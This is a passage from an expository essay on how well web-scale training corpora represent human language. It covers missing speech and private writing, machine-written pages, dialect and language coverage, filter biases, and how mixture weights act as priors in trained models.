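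The point about further training is weaker, because training can take a model away from its corpus without bringing it closer to the language. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (Nissim, 2026) gives the example of Italian. Researchers made several "Italian" models by further training Meta's Llama models, and only about 0.11% of Llama 2's original training text was Italian. Much of the further training used instructions that another model had translated from English, and the tests were often translations too. One English exam question asks what your hallux is, and the answer is "big toe". In Italian both are "alluce", so the translated question contains its own answer.

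Nissim thinks this process, followed by training to make models safe and helpful, produces "nobody's language". The paper tentatively suggests that researchers build two kinds of model. Assistants could use an openly artificial language, while smaller models for studying language would learn from text with as little filtering and translation as possible.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, accepts that a language model is a model of a corpus but denies that this is a criticism. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined a language as everything that people say and write. On this definition, a language is an enormous corpus, and a model trained on part of it is an incomplete model of the language. Borchmann agrees that current training corpora are far from the whole, and recommends choosing texts by their circulation and influence and weighting them to reflect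 how people use language.

Defining a language as the totality of its texts gives the weights a definite meaning but doesn't make them easier to find. It leads back to the case for proportional sampling and its difficulties. Circulation can be measured, at least for print, but influence can't, and the circularity Váradi described still keeps a compiler from knowing the true proportions.

Philosophers of science are used to models that leave things out. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, note that astronomers once predicted the positions of the planets accurately with models that put the Earth at the centre. A scientific model can be good for one purpose and bad for another, and they argue that how well a language model fits human language depends on which aspect of language it is supposed to represent. By that standard, a corpus can be useful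 without representing English perfectly, but its builders have to say what it is for.

### Naming the variety

Grieve and colleagues recommend that builders name a target variety, the particular kind of language they want to model, and then sample it. This avoids the argument over whether Scots is a dialect of English or a separate language, because Scots is a variety either way.

They also claim that every corpus represents some variety, namely the smallest one that includes all its texts. This is true by definition, so we learn little from it about how good the corpus is. For example, the smallest variety that includes a contract from Glasgow, a sermon from Texas and a weather forecast from Sydney is something like recent public English, but a corpus of those three texts would be almost useless for describing it. The useful part of the proposal is the advice to choose the target variety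 before collecting the texts.

This largely answers the question for a small target. A compiler who wants to represent one politician's speeches can list them and may be able to collect them all. But Grieve and colleagues also count English as a variety, and a compiler who targets English still has to decide how much of it is conversation. They say that sampling a variety accurately requires a model of its internal structure, including its smaller varieties. For a whole language, then, their proposal changes the question from whether a corpus can represent it to how well, but the compiler still has to find the proportions of those smaller varieties.

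Narrowing the target to one dialect doesn't always remove the problem either. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) adapts existing models to Québec French, which still required choosing a mix of formal and informal text. The study used five versions of its corpus, from entirely formal to entirely informal, and tested the two extremes on nine models and the full range on one. When a source ran short, the researchers added other text of the same register instead of repeating the source.

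A developer may not want a corpus that represents a variety accurately. Grieve and colleagues admit that a model trained on a socially balanced corpus of English could still write racist text, because some English text is racist. They suggest that developers could give more weight to the language of socially disadvantaged groups. That may be a good idea, but it is a judgement about how a model should behave, and the weighted corpus would no longer show how often people use each variety.

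It is also unclear whether machine-written text belongs to the population. Grieve and colleagues would include it, because people increasingly send and read it as they do any other text, and they treat the difference between human and machine writing as another difference in register. Nissim would prefer to call it something other than natural language. Even under the broader definition, most of the trillions of synthetic tokens that developers generate for training would be hard to include, because nobody used them to communicate.

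Naming a target does let other people check whether the corpus meets it, but only if they know where the texts came from. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect corpora, warns that a collection of social media posts without such records represents the users of a platform instead of the speakers of a dialect. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) proposes attaching a "language card" to each dataset, listing the varieties it contains. Its test case is Luxembourgish, for which models performed differently on standard spelling and on the same text with spelling variation added. Developers of web corpora would find such a card hard to fill in, because they usually know the address of a page but not who wrote it.

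## How much speech and private writing web corpora leave out

A crawler can collect only language that somebody has put online. Most speech is never recorded, and most messages and emails stay private, so even a very large web corpus draws on a small part of a language. Researchers can estimate how small, because they have measured how much people talk and how much text the web holds.

### How many words people speak

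The psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues published the first good measurement of daily speech in 2007, after having 396 university students carry small audio recorders. These recorders switch on at intervals, typically for 30 seconds five times an hour, without the wearer knowing when. At that rate they capture about 4% of the day, so researchers transcribe the recordings and scale up the word count. A student with 600 recorded words would be estimated to have spoken 14,400 that day. Women averaged 16,215 words a day and men 15,669.

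Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, repeated the measurement with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. Women averaged 13,349 words a day and men 11,950. Individual estimates ranged from under 100 to over 120,000. Speaking 120,000 words at 150 words a minute would take more than 13 hours, so the scaling up probably inflated the highest estimates somewhat.

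These averages are well below those of 2007. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026), in *Sliding Into Silence?*, arranged the same 22 studies by date and found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. Mehl told Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, that the new average is about 12,700. A fall of 338 a year would take 16,000 words down to about 11,300 in fourteen years, so 12,700 looks more like the average for the whole period than the level in 2019. Fortune's *We're me-maxxing so much we're saying 30 percent fewer words a day* (2026) reports a 28% fall, which also implies a final level below 12,000.

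The studies recruited people for research on different topics, such as breast cancer or divorce, so some of the decline may come from differences in who took part. Nearly all the participants lived in Western countries, and Mehl warns against extending the trend to the rest of the world. The same caution applies to any estimate of how much people worldwide say in a day.

### Speech compared with public text

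If 8 billion people each speak 12,700 words a day, that is about 100 trillion words. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so they speak roughly 127 trillion tokens a day.

The best-known estimates of how much public text exists come from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, to estimate the size of the part of the web that search engines can reach. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full model, which allows for growth and for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion.

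The estimate for the whole web is based instead on the number of internet users and the amount of text people upload to large platforms. It comes to 3,100 trillion tokens, including pages that search engines can't reach. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a figure of this size that also covers private data.

| Body of text | Trillions of tokens | Time humanity takes to speak as much |
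|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1's training text | 15 | 3 hours |
| Common Crawl | 130 | 1 day |
| Indexed web | 510 | 4 days |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 24 days |

Despite the large uncertainty in these estimates, three decades of web pages hold less language than people speak in a couple of months. The 95% interval for the indexed web runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. If people spoke an average of only 6,000 words a day and the web were at the top of its range, the indexed web would equal five weeks of talk. At 16,000 words a day and the bottom of the range, it would equal about 20 hours. The conversion from words to tokens is based on English, and many other languages need more tokens per word, which would make the total for speech larger.

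More recent figures are similar. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens and most training sets between 200 billion and 20 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can train on only 10% to 40% of the indexed web after removing duplicates, or about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) separately guesses 60 to 160 trillion.

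It is fairer to compare a year of speech with a year of new text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. At 127 trillion tokens a day, speech comes to about 46,000 trillion a year, which is 90 to 260 times as much. Under production weighting by words, everything people post online in a year would make up about 1% of a corpus or less, though reception weighting would give it a larger share.

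The web has very little conversation, and what it has is far from a random sample. If the sample were random, the amount left out would matter little, since a few billion words of conversation would be ample for studying common features of English speech.

### Private messages and email

Private writing is harder to measure because only the companies that carry it can count it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2020 that WhatsApp was delivering about 100 billion messages a day. The Radicati Group, a market research firm, estimated that people and companies sent about 360 billion emails a day in 2024, but a large share of email is advertising, automatic notices and spam.

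If a WhatsApp message averages ten words, the service carries a trillion words a day. If one email in ten is written by one person to another, and those emails average 50 words, email adds 1.8 trillion. Together that is 2.8 trillion words a day, or about 3.5 trillion tokens. Over a year it comes to nearly 1,300 trillion tokens, which is more than twice the size of the indexed web but only about 3% of what people say aloud. These figures rest on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of several, and they leave out every other messaging service.

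Mehl suggests that typing may have made up for the fall in talking. This seems unlikely for most people, since typing the roughly 4,700 lost words would take nearly two hours at 40 words a minute.

Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their forecast of training data because they expect legal problems to keep developers from using messages at scale, and because the messages are split among competing platforms. Few people would want their messages in a training corpus. Privacy also limits what researchers can share about speech. Tidwell and colleagues have 631,030 recordings from people's ordinary days, probably containing around four million words if the recordings average 30 seconds, but they can't release the audio or the transcripts.

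### How much speech a web corpus contains

Some speech does reach the web in written form, as interviews, speeches and transcripts. The second version of the HPLT corpus, the collection that Burchell and colleagues built from web archives, allows a rough measurement because they ran a register classifier over it. The classifier gives each page a score for each of nine main registers, and every score above 0.4 becomes a label, so a page can have one label, several or none. These are the results for English:

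| Label | Share |
|---|---|
| Informational description | 27.1% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion, such as advertising | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion, such as forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | 3.3% |
| How-to and instructions | 1.8% |
| Lyrics and poems | 0.5% |
| Spoken | 0.2% |
| Several labels | 23.6% |
| No label | 2.5% |

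The 0.2% figure is uncertain. On the five languages used to train it, the classifier scored 77% on a measure that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. If it wrongly labelled one page in a thousand as "spoken", half of the pages in that 0.2% would not be speech.

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used the same classifier's labels and found much more speech. They counted about 32 billion spoken tokens in English, 1.1% of the 2.85 trillion they list across the nine main registers.

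Part of the difference is probably because Myntti and colleagues used a version without the final round of cleaning. They worried that cleaning would remove some registers more than others. One cleaning rule drops any document whose segments average fewer than five words, which could easily remove a transcript full of short replies like "yeah" and "not really".

Burchell and colleagues also don't specify whether their percentages count pages or tokens, which matters because interviews and speeches are long. An average English page in the collection has about 650 words. If 0.2% of its 4.39 billion English pages are speech, that is 8.8 million pages. At about 2,900 words each, the length of a 20-minute talk, those pages would hold 32 billion tokens. So page length alone could account for the gap.

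The 0.2% also excludes any page with a second label. A newspaper's interview with a footballer may be labelled both narrative and spoken, and it would then fall in the 23.6% with several labels. It is unclear whether Myntti and colleagues include such pages in their 32 billion.

Whichever figure is better, hardly any of this is everyday conversation. Myntti and colleagues give interviews and speeches as examples of the register, and in these people often prepare what they say and usually expect an audience. Forums have almost ten times as many tokens and are closer to conversation in some ways. People reply to one another there, but they type their replies and have time to revise them.

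### The ceiling on a proportional corpus

The supply of speech limits the size of a proportional corpus. If speech must make up a share s of the corpus and T tokens of speech are available, the corpus can have at most T/s tokens without repetition. Biber estimates that conversations make up 90% of texts. If we treat that figure as a share of tokens, 32 billion spoken tokens support a corpus of 32/0.9, or about 36 billion tokens, which is about 0.2% of Llama 3.1's training text.

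A developer who wanted a longer run would have to repeat the speech. A run of a trillion tokens needs 900 billion tokens of speech, so it would go through the available 32 billion about 28 times, and a run of 15 trillion would go through them about 420 times. If forums count as conversation, the supply rises to 346 billion tokens, and the trillion-token run needs fewer than three passes.

Myntti and colleagues trained a model on their spoken text alone, repeating it 3.1 times to reach 100 billion tokens. This repetition is probably harmless, and they justified it by citing experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which up to about four passes lowered performance only slightly.

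Training on the same speech 28 times would waste much of the computing power. Villalobos and colleagues use a formula, fitted to models trained on repeated text, that converts repetition into an equivalent amount of fresh text. By this formula, the most that repetition can achieve is equivalent to between three and 15 times the original amount, but they lower the top of that range to five because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. At five times the original 32 billion tokens, the model would learn about as much from its 900 billion tokens of speech as from 160 billion fresh ones.

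Some of these limits depend on how a model learns. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass hides different words, and the models could go through the same text up to 100 times without overfitting, which means fitting the training text better while getting worse on new text. But this method doesn't add conversations that the corpus lacks, so after a hundred passes over interviews and speeches, a model would still have seen almost no household arguments.

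### Transcribing video and podcasts

Recordings are a much larger source of speech than web pages. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and between 500 billion and a trillion seconds of public audio. At 150 words a minute, the video would yield about 31 trillion tokens if someone talked throughout, and the audio two or three trillion more. If people talk for only half of the video, it would still yield around 16 trillion tokens, which is 500 times the spoken text in HPLT and enough to make up 90% of a corpus the size of Llama 3.1's. Even the full amount would equal only about six hours of what humanity says, and it is spread over many languages.

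Developers also have a commercial reason to use speech. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that finding enough data for the largest training runs of 2030 may be hard, but that machine-written text and other media, such as video, should make it possible. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had already transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. At 9,000 words an hour, that is about 11 billion tokens.

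Open collections are growing too. YouTube-Commons, which Pleias released in 2024, has nearly 45 billion words of transcripts, counting machine translations, from about three million freely licensed videos. The Structured Podcast Research Corpus, which Litterer, Jurgens and Card described in a 2025 paper, has transcripts of 1.1 million English podcast episodes from May and June 2020, or about 6.6 billion words if episodes average 40 minutes.

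Most of this is still talk for an audience. A person explaining how to fix a bicycle on camera speaks without interruption and assumes that the viewers know nothing, while friends in a kitchen interrupt each other and leave out what they both know. Recordings made for research come closer to private conversation. Meta's Seamless Interaction dataset, released in 2025, has more than 4,000 hours of face-to-face conversation between pairs of people, some of them improvising from prompts. That would be around 36 million words, three times the size of the Spoken BNC2014 but less than 0.2% of the spoken text in HPLT.

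Anyone building a proportional corpus would therefore have plenty of broadcast speech but very little of the private conversation they need. They could still use that small amount to measure how different the broadcasts are. Following Biber, they would count features like questions and short replies in both, and then at least know what the podcasts were missing.

Transcripts also lose much of what makes speech different from writing. A plain transcript leaves out pauses, stress, laughter and gestures, and often the points where two people talk at once, so a reader may not be able to tell whether "Oh, great" is sincere or sarcastic. Automatic systems tend to delete "um", repeated words and false starts, which makes the text easier to read but less like speech. A linguist who used these transcripts to measure how often speakers restart a sentence would get a figure that is far too low.

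In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's transcription program, Whisper, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. This happened more often with people who have a language disorder, who pause for longer. Speech programs have improved since then, but any system that fills silence with likely words will make transcripts of unusual speakers look more like typical speech.

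A developer can avoid transcription by training a model directly on sound. Epoch AI estimates that a compressed recording takes up to 100 tokens a second, while a transcript of ordinary speech takes about three, so the recording could need up to about 30 times as many tokens. Some of the extra tokens encode tone and timing, but others encode background noise and the speaker's voice. The weight of speech in the corpus would therefore depend heavily on whether a developer counts words, minutes or tokens.

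### Pages that machines wrote

Speech is scarce on the web, but machine-written text is becoming common. Machine translation was already widespread before chatbots. Myntti and colleagues found about 306 billion tokens of machine-translated text in the English part of HPLT, almost ten times the amount of spoken text. Burchell and colleagues had already removed pages whose code showed that a program had translated them, but they caution that they removed only some of the machine-made content because it is hard to detect. Chatbots contributed very little, since nearly all of the HPLT crawls date from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT or within weeks of its release.

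Later crawls appear to contain much more machine-written text. In 2025, the marketing company Graphite analyzed 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, published from January 2020 to May 2025. A detection program classified about half of the articles from late 2024 onward as mostly machine-written, and the share then stopped rising. The program also flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. Correcting for these false alarms lowers the estimate only from 50% to about 48%, but detectors may do worse on text from newer models or text that a person has edited.

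The share of pages counted as machine-written also depends on the definition. Ahrefs, which sells tools for analysing websites, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. About 74% contained some machine-written text, but only 2.5% seemed to be entirely machine-written. A page where someone used a chatbot to tidy two paragraphs counts only in the first figure. Both studies measured only new pages, and neither weighted pages by how many people read them.

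The free software library wordfreq estimates how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. Its sources included Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books and web pages, and its conversational writing came mainly from Twitter and Reddit. In September 2024 its author, Robyn Speer, announced that its data would stop at about 2021. One reason was that chatbots had filled the web with text that nobody wrote to communicate anything, and this text was harder to recognise and filter out than earlier spam. Speer gave the example of "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that its overall frequency rose about tenfold.

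Another reason was that Twitter and Reddit had restricted or begun to charge for access to their posts. The library lost its best sources of informal language at about the same time as its web text became unreliable. Speer also no longer wanted to do work that resembled generative AI or might benefit it.

Recorded speech gives only partial protection from this. Yakura and colleagues studied 740,249 hours of academic talks and podcasts and found that "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT became more common soon after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot had helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from their reading. A compiler can exclude the scripted speech if the speakers admit to using such scripts, but the words that speakers have picked up belong in the corpus, because they have become part of how people talk.

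## Which speakers, dialects and languages web corpora contain

Web corpora seldom record who wrote a page, so researchers have to infer whose language a corpus contains. Some look for the grammar and vocabulary of a dialect, while others use the places texts came from or what authors write about themselves. Most of this work is on English in the United States.

### African American Language in 12 corpora

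African American Language, which many but not all Black Americans use, is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and a speaker can say "he at home" without "is". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for the variety in 12 open pretraining corpora. They used a 2016 classifier trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census figures. It estimates how closely a document's language matches African American, Hispanic, white and other varieties, and they counted a document if African American was the most likely match. For the four largest corpora, they checked samples of 250 gigabytes.

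| Corpus | Share of documents in African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| OLMo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The paper's raw counts imply higher shares for two of the samples, about 0.4% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for OLMo-mix, but all the figures are tiny. Deas and colleagues compare them with the make-up of the American population. That standard is too strict because the corpora include English from other countries and Black Americans write many web pages in mainstream English. But if half of the pages were American, Black Americans wrote an eighth of those, and only one in ten of their pages used the dialect, the share would still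 be about 0.6%, eight times the figure for C4.

The classifier also makes many mistakes. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts it rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Weighted by the number of documents at each probability level, the share of texts rated above 50% that had any features of the dialect was about 42%. If that held for all the documents counted in C4, the dialect's true share would be nearer 0.03%. The classifier probably misses some documents too, because it learned from tweets, so the exact share is unknown.

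The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that most of those were not written by a person. The others included social media posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the C4 documents shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real register of the dialect, but a model that learned it from them would poorly represent how people talk at home.

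The annotators also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more often than expected by chance, so the figure is weak evidence.

### How older filters removed some groups

The best-documented cases of filters removing some groups' text more than others' come from corpora built between 2019 and 2023. C4 excluded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, originally compiled to filter a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step and ran the tweet classifier on both versions. The list had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English.

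Only about 31% of the deleted pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled were on largely sexual topics, while others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of the deleted pages they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. The word list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so a deleted page averaged about 1,400 tokens and a surviving one about 430. Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word, whatever their subject.

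The list explains only a small part of the shortage, however. Without it, African American Language would have made up 0.11% of C4 instead of 0.07%. Most of the shortage comes from what people put online, what the crawler reached and C4's other rules. Two of those rules, deleting every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark and dropping documents of fewer than five sentences, are especially likely to remove informal writing.

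Quality classifiers give higher scores to writing from some places than from others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

Each effect was modest, but together they add up. A doubling of local house prices, or a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, added about one percentage point to the average score. Compare a school in an entirely rural county, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000, with an equally large one in an entirely urban county, where 60% have degrees and homes cost $800,000. The fitted model predicts that the urban school's articles would score about 12 points higher (6.9 from urbanization,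 2.4 from degrees and 3.0 from house prices). These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject affected the score much more than place did. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. For essays from an English test, the score depended far more on the question than on the examiners' grade. News from factually unreliable outlets scored as well as news from reliable ones. The filter was largely measuring topic and formality, which put people at a disadvantage if they wrote about low-scoring topics or in a personal way.

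In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found the same preference for certain topics among adults. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing the owner, paired each with another page from the same site, and ran ten filters on those other pages, one of them a version of the GPT-3 classifier. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, home inspectors lost 33% of theirs and estate agents 23%. When they kept only the top tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages survived. Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors.

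Programs that check whether a page is in English had a different bias. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were product lists, which score badly wherever they come from, but Asian pages still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Many of them mix English with Chinese or another language, and the programs are designed for pages in one language. Others are full of local names that the programs misclassify as a foreign language.

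### Newer filters

Some developers have dropped the word list, and Penedo and colleagues block known adult sites by address instead. Olmo 3's ranking within topics should help home inspectors, but it doesn't protect a dialect, because a page in African American Language is still ranked against mainstream pages on the same topic.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered collection, and 13 of them scored African American Language lower than mainstream English. The lower scores may have causes other than dialect. The researchers chose documents to which the tweet classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, and at that level the annotators had found features of the dialect in under a third of the C4 texts. The filters may therefore have been rejecting lists of search terms, as they should. The mainstream documents were also about 50%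 longer, and quality filters tend to give longer documents higher scores.

The move toward educational text probably matters more. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and its share of African American Language is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Some of the lost text will be lyrics and junk, but people seldom write textbooks in the dialect, so a developer who selects for educational value will remove nearly all of the dialect without intending to.

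### English and other languages

English is by far the most common language on the web, but its share depends on the measure. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of websites whose language it could identify, followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. English makes up about 40% of documents across Common Crawl's collections.

Dividing a language's share of web pages by its speakers' share of the world's population shows how over- or underrepresented the language is on the web. The figures below for Gujarati, spoken mainly in western India, and Amharic, spoken mainly in Ethiopia, come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report based on Common Crawl's statistics for August 2026. The English figure is the 40% for all collections combined, and the table assumes a world population of 8 billion.

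| Language | Native speakers | Share of people | Share of pages | Pages ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 390 million | 4.9% | 40% | 8.2 |
| Gujarati | 65.5 million | 0.82% | 0.0127% | 0.016 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 0.44% | 0.0046% | 0.011 |

English therefore has over 500 times as many pages per native speaker as Gujarati. In a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, the size of Common Crawl's June 2026 collection, there would be about two pages for every native speaker of English and one page for every 245 native speakers of Gujarati. Counting all English speakers, about 1.5 billion people, lowers the ratio of English's share of pages to its share of the world's population to 2.1, still more than a hundred times the ratio for Gujarati.

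Comparing tokens would be better, but the figures for the two smaller languages count pages. The difference is too small to matter here, because the ratio would stay below 0.05 even if Gujarati pages had three times as many tokens as the average page. The ratio doesn't measure how much people use Gujarati, since many of its speakers are bilingual and may write online in English or Hindi.

Common Crawl's crawler makes the imbalance worse because it favours sites that many others link to, and fewer sites are likely to link to one in Gujarati. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had "always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to send in the addresses of sites they knew. It also recruited volunteers to label the language of web pages. Developers can use the resulting test set, described in *CommonLID* (2026), to check their language-identification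 programs on the kind of text those programs have to sort.

### What the multilingual corpora added

The newest corpora cover far more languages than earlier ones. Burchell and colleagues published 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages, and Oepen and colleagues nearly quadrupled the amount of text. Penedo and colleagues covered the most languages, with 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2. Even if each combination were a separate language, FineWeb2 would cover only about a quarter of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

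Only 203 of the 1,868 collections have at least 10,000 documents, and about a third have 100 or fewer. Penedo and colleagues found that 70% of the collections took more than half of their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A corpus of encyclopedia articles and translated scripture can't show how people talk or write to one another in the language.

Bible text makes up much of the web corpus for some languages, partly because they have little else online. Another reason is that language identification programs need examples of each language, and for many languages the only clean examples are from the Bible. A program trained only on scripture may fail to recognise a forum post in the same language, which keeps the post out of the corpus.

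Even a low error rate can fill a small language's collection with pages in other languages. Suppose a language accounts for one page in a million, and the language-identification program wrongly gives its label to one in 100,000 of all other pages. The program will then find ten wrong pages for every right one. Penedo and colleagues report that wrong pages sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's collection when a large language closely resembled it. They compiled lists of words common in each language and rare in others, then dropped most documents that contained none of them. They applied this filter to about a third of the languages, and for some it raised the share of correctly labelled documents by almost 30%.

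For better-resourced languages, the quality is much higher. Burchell and colleagues read random documents in 22 languages that members of their team spoke. In most of these languages, 0% to 3% of the documents were in the wrong language. The exceptions were Asturian (31%), Scottish Gaelic (11%) and Norwegian Nynorsk (7%), which are all closely related to larger languages. The check provides little evidence about languages that nobody on the team spoke, and these are the most likely to have poor data.

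Adapting the filters to each language also improved the trained models. Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages that Penedo and colleagues tested. In some languages a corpus that specialists had built by hand was better still, so local knowledge remains useful.

### Languages without writing

Perhaps 3,000 of the world's languages have no established writing system. Their speakers may write in another language, or improvise spellings in messages that web crawlers don't collect. Better filtering can't add these languages to a text corpus. A developer would first have to record and transcribe speech, choosing how to spell it.

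Signed languages have the same problem in a more extreme form. There are well over a hundred, each with its own vocabulary and grammar, and American Sign Language is not a signed form of English. Linguists have notations for signing, but deaf communities don't generally use them for everyday writing. Grieve and colleagues count signed communication as text. By that definition, a web corpus leaves out whole languages, and their signers may appear in it only through what they write in English or another spoken language. Online videos contain plenty of signing, but speech recognition software can't transcribe it, and English captions are translations.

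### Whether to accept the skew

The main argument for accepting the skew is that models carry over what they learn in one language to others. Burchell and colleagues note that models trained on "ostensibly English data" have shown impressive abilities in other languages. A model that has learned chemistry from English pages may need only enough Gujarati to express it. But corpora labelled as English usually contain some text in other languages, so these models had probably been trained on some of the languages in which they did surprisingly well.

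There is also too little clean text to correct the proportions. Suppose a language has a million speakers and 10,000 documents of 1,750 tokens each, which is more documents than most of the FineWeb2 collections have. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, a share proportional to its number of speakers would be about 1.9 billion tokens, so the model would have to train on the same documents more than a hundred times.

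The proportions themselves also do little harm to a language like Gujarati. The model can tell from the first word which language it is reading, and by the mixture formula a share of 0.0127% adds at most about 13 bits to the model's loss on a text. The harm comes from having too little varied Gujarati to learn from. The proportions can matter more for a dialect. African American Language shares most of its words with mainstream English, so a model may keep expecting mainstream grammar throughout a short message.

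Grieve and colleagues object to the skew because they expect a model to work badly for people whose language is rare in its training data. They also warn that it may repeat hostile descriptions of groups that are written about mostly by outsiders. Some of the problem has reached later stages of training, where reward models score a chatbot's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that these models were on average 4% less accurate on African American Language. Transfer from other languages can't fix all of this, because jokes and polite forms of address, unlike chemistry, differ between languages.

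Speakers do not always want corpora to include more of their text. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather developers left their work out, and Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A chatbot can understand a dialect without replying in it, but it still needs text in that dialect to learn from. Developers who choose training text by test scores have little incentive to include African American Language, because the standard tests contain hardly any of it.

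Adding more of what is already online would mean more lyrics and advertising. Recordings of ordinary conversation would be better, if speakers agreed to their use. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on transcripts from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, and 11 were more likely to keep the transcripts than tweets or lyrics. But those transcripts totaled only about 700,000 words, fewer than the Brown corpus.

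## What the proportions of a corpus change in a trained model

Web corpora contain little conversation and very little dialect, but that alone doesn't determine how well a trained model will handle either. A register's weight in the training mixture sets both how strongly the model expects that register before the context gives any clue and how much text the model has to learn it from.

### Weights as a prior

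The earlier calculation for a corpus of conversation and academic prose extends to any number of registers. For a model that has learned its corpus perfectly, a register's prior, meaning its probability before any context, is its mixture weight. Bayes' rule then gives:

weight given to register i = wᵢ·Pᵢ(context) / (w₁·P₁(context) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(context))

Here Pᵢ(context) is the probability that a text in register i would begin with the words so far. The model's prediction for the next word is the average of the registers' next-word probabilities, using these updated weights.

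If speech makes up 1% of a corpus and a text opens with words that are 100 times as likely in speech as in the rest of the corpus, the updated weight of speech is 0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99), or about 50%. If speech made up 90% of the corpus, the same opening would raise its weight to 99.9%. An opening 10,000 times as likely in speech would raise the weight to 99% even if speech made up only 1% of the corpus.

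The starting odds of speech are 1 to 99 in one of these corpora and 9 to 1 in the other, a difference of a factor of 891. If each word of a transcript is on average 1.4 times as likely in speech as in writing, and the words count as independent evidence, about 20 words are enough to offset this difference.

A trained model doesn't apply this formula explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that pretraining leaves a model with a quick approximation to Bayes' rule, which works well on familiar kinds of text but inherits the assumptions built into the pretraining mixture. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) isolates the updating by training a model only on sequences from invented languages, with a new language for every sequence, so that the model can reduce its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far. The best possible predictor in that setting is Bayesian,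 and its predictions sharpen as the sequence gets longer.

The prior shows most clearly when a model writes freely. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) mixed examples of unwanted behaviour into the training text. The unwanted share of the model's free output stayed at around 40% when the mix was constant, and rose when the share in the training text increased during training.

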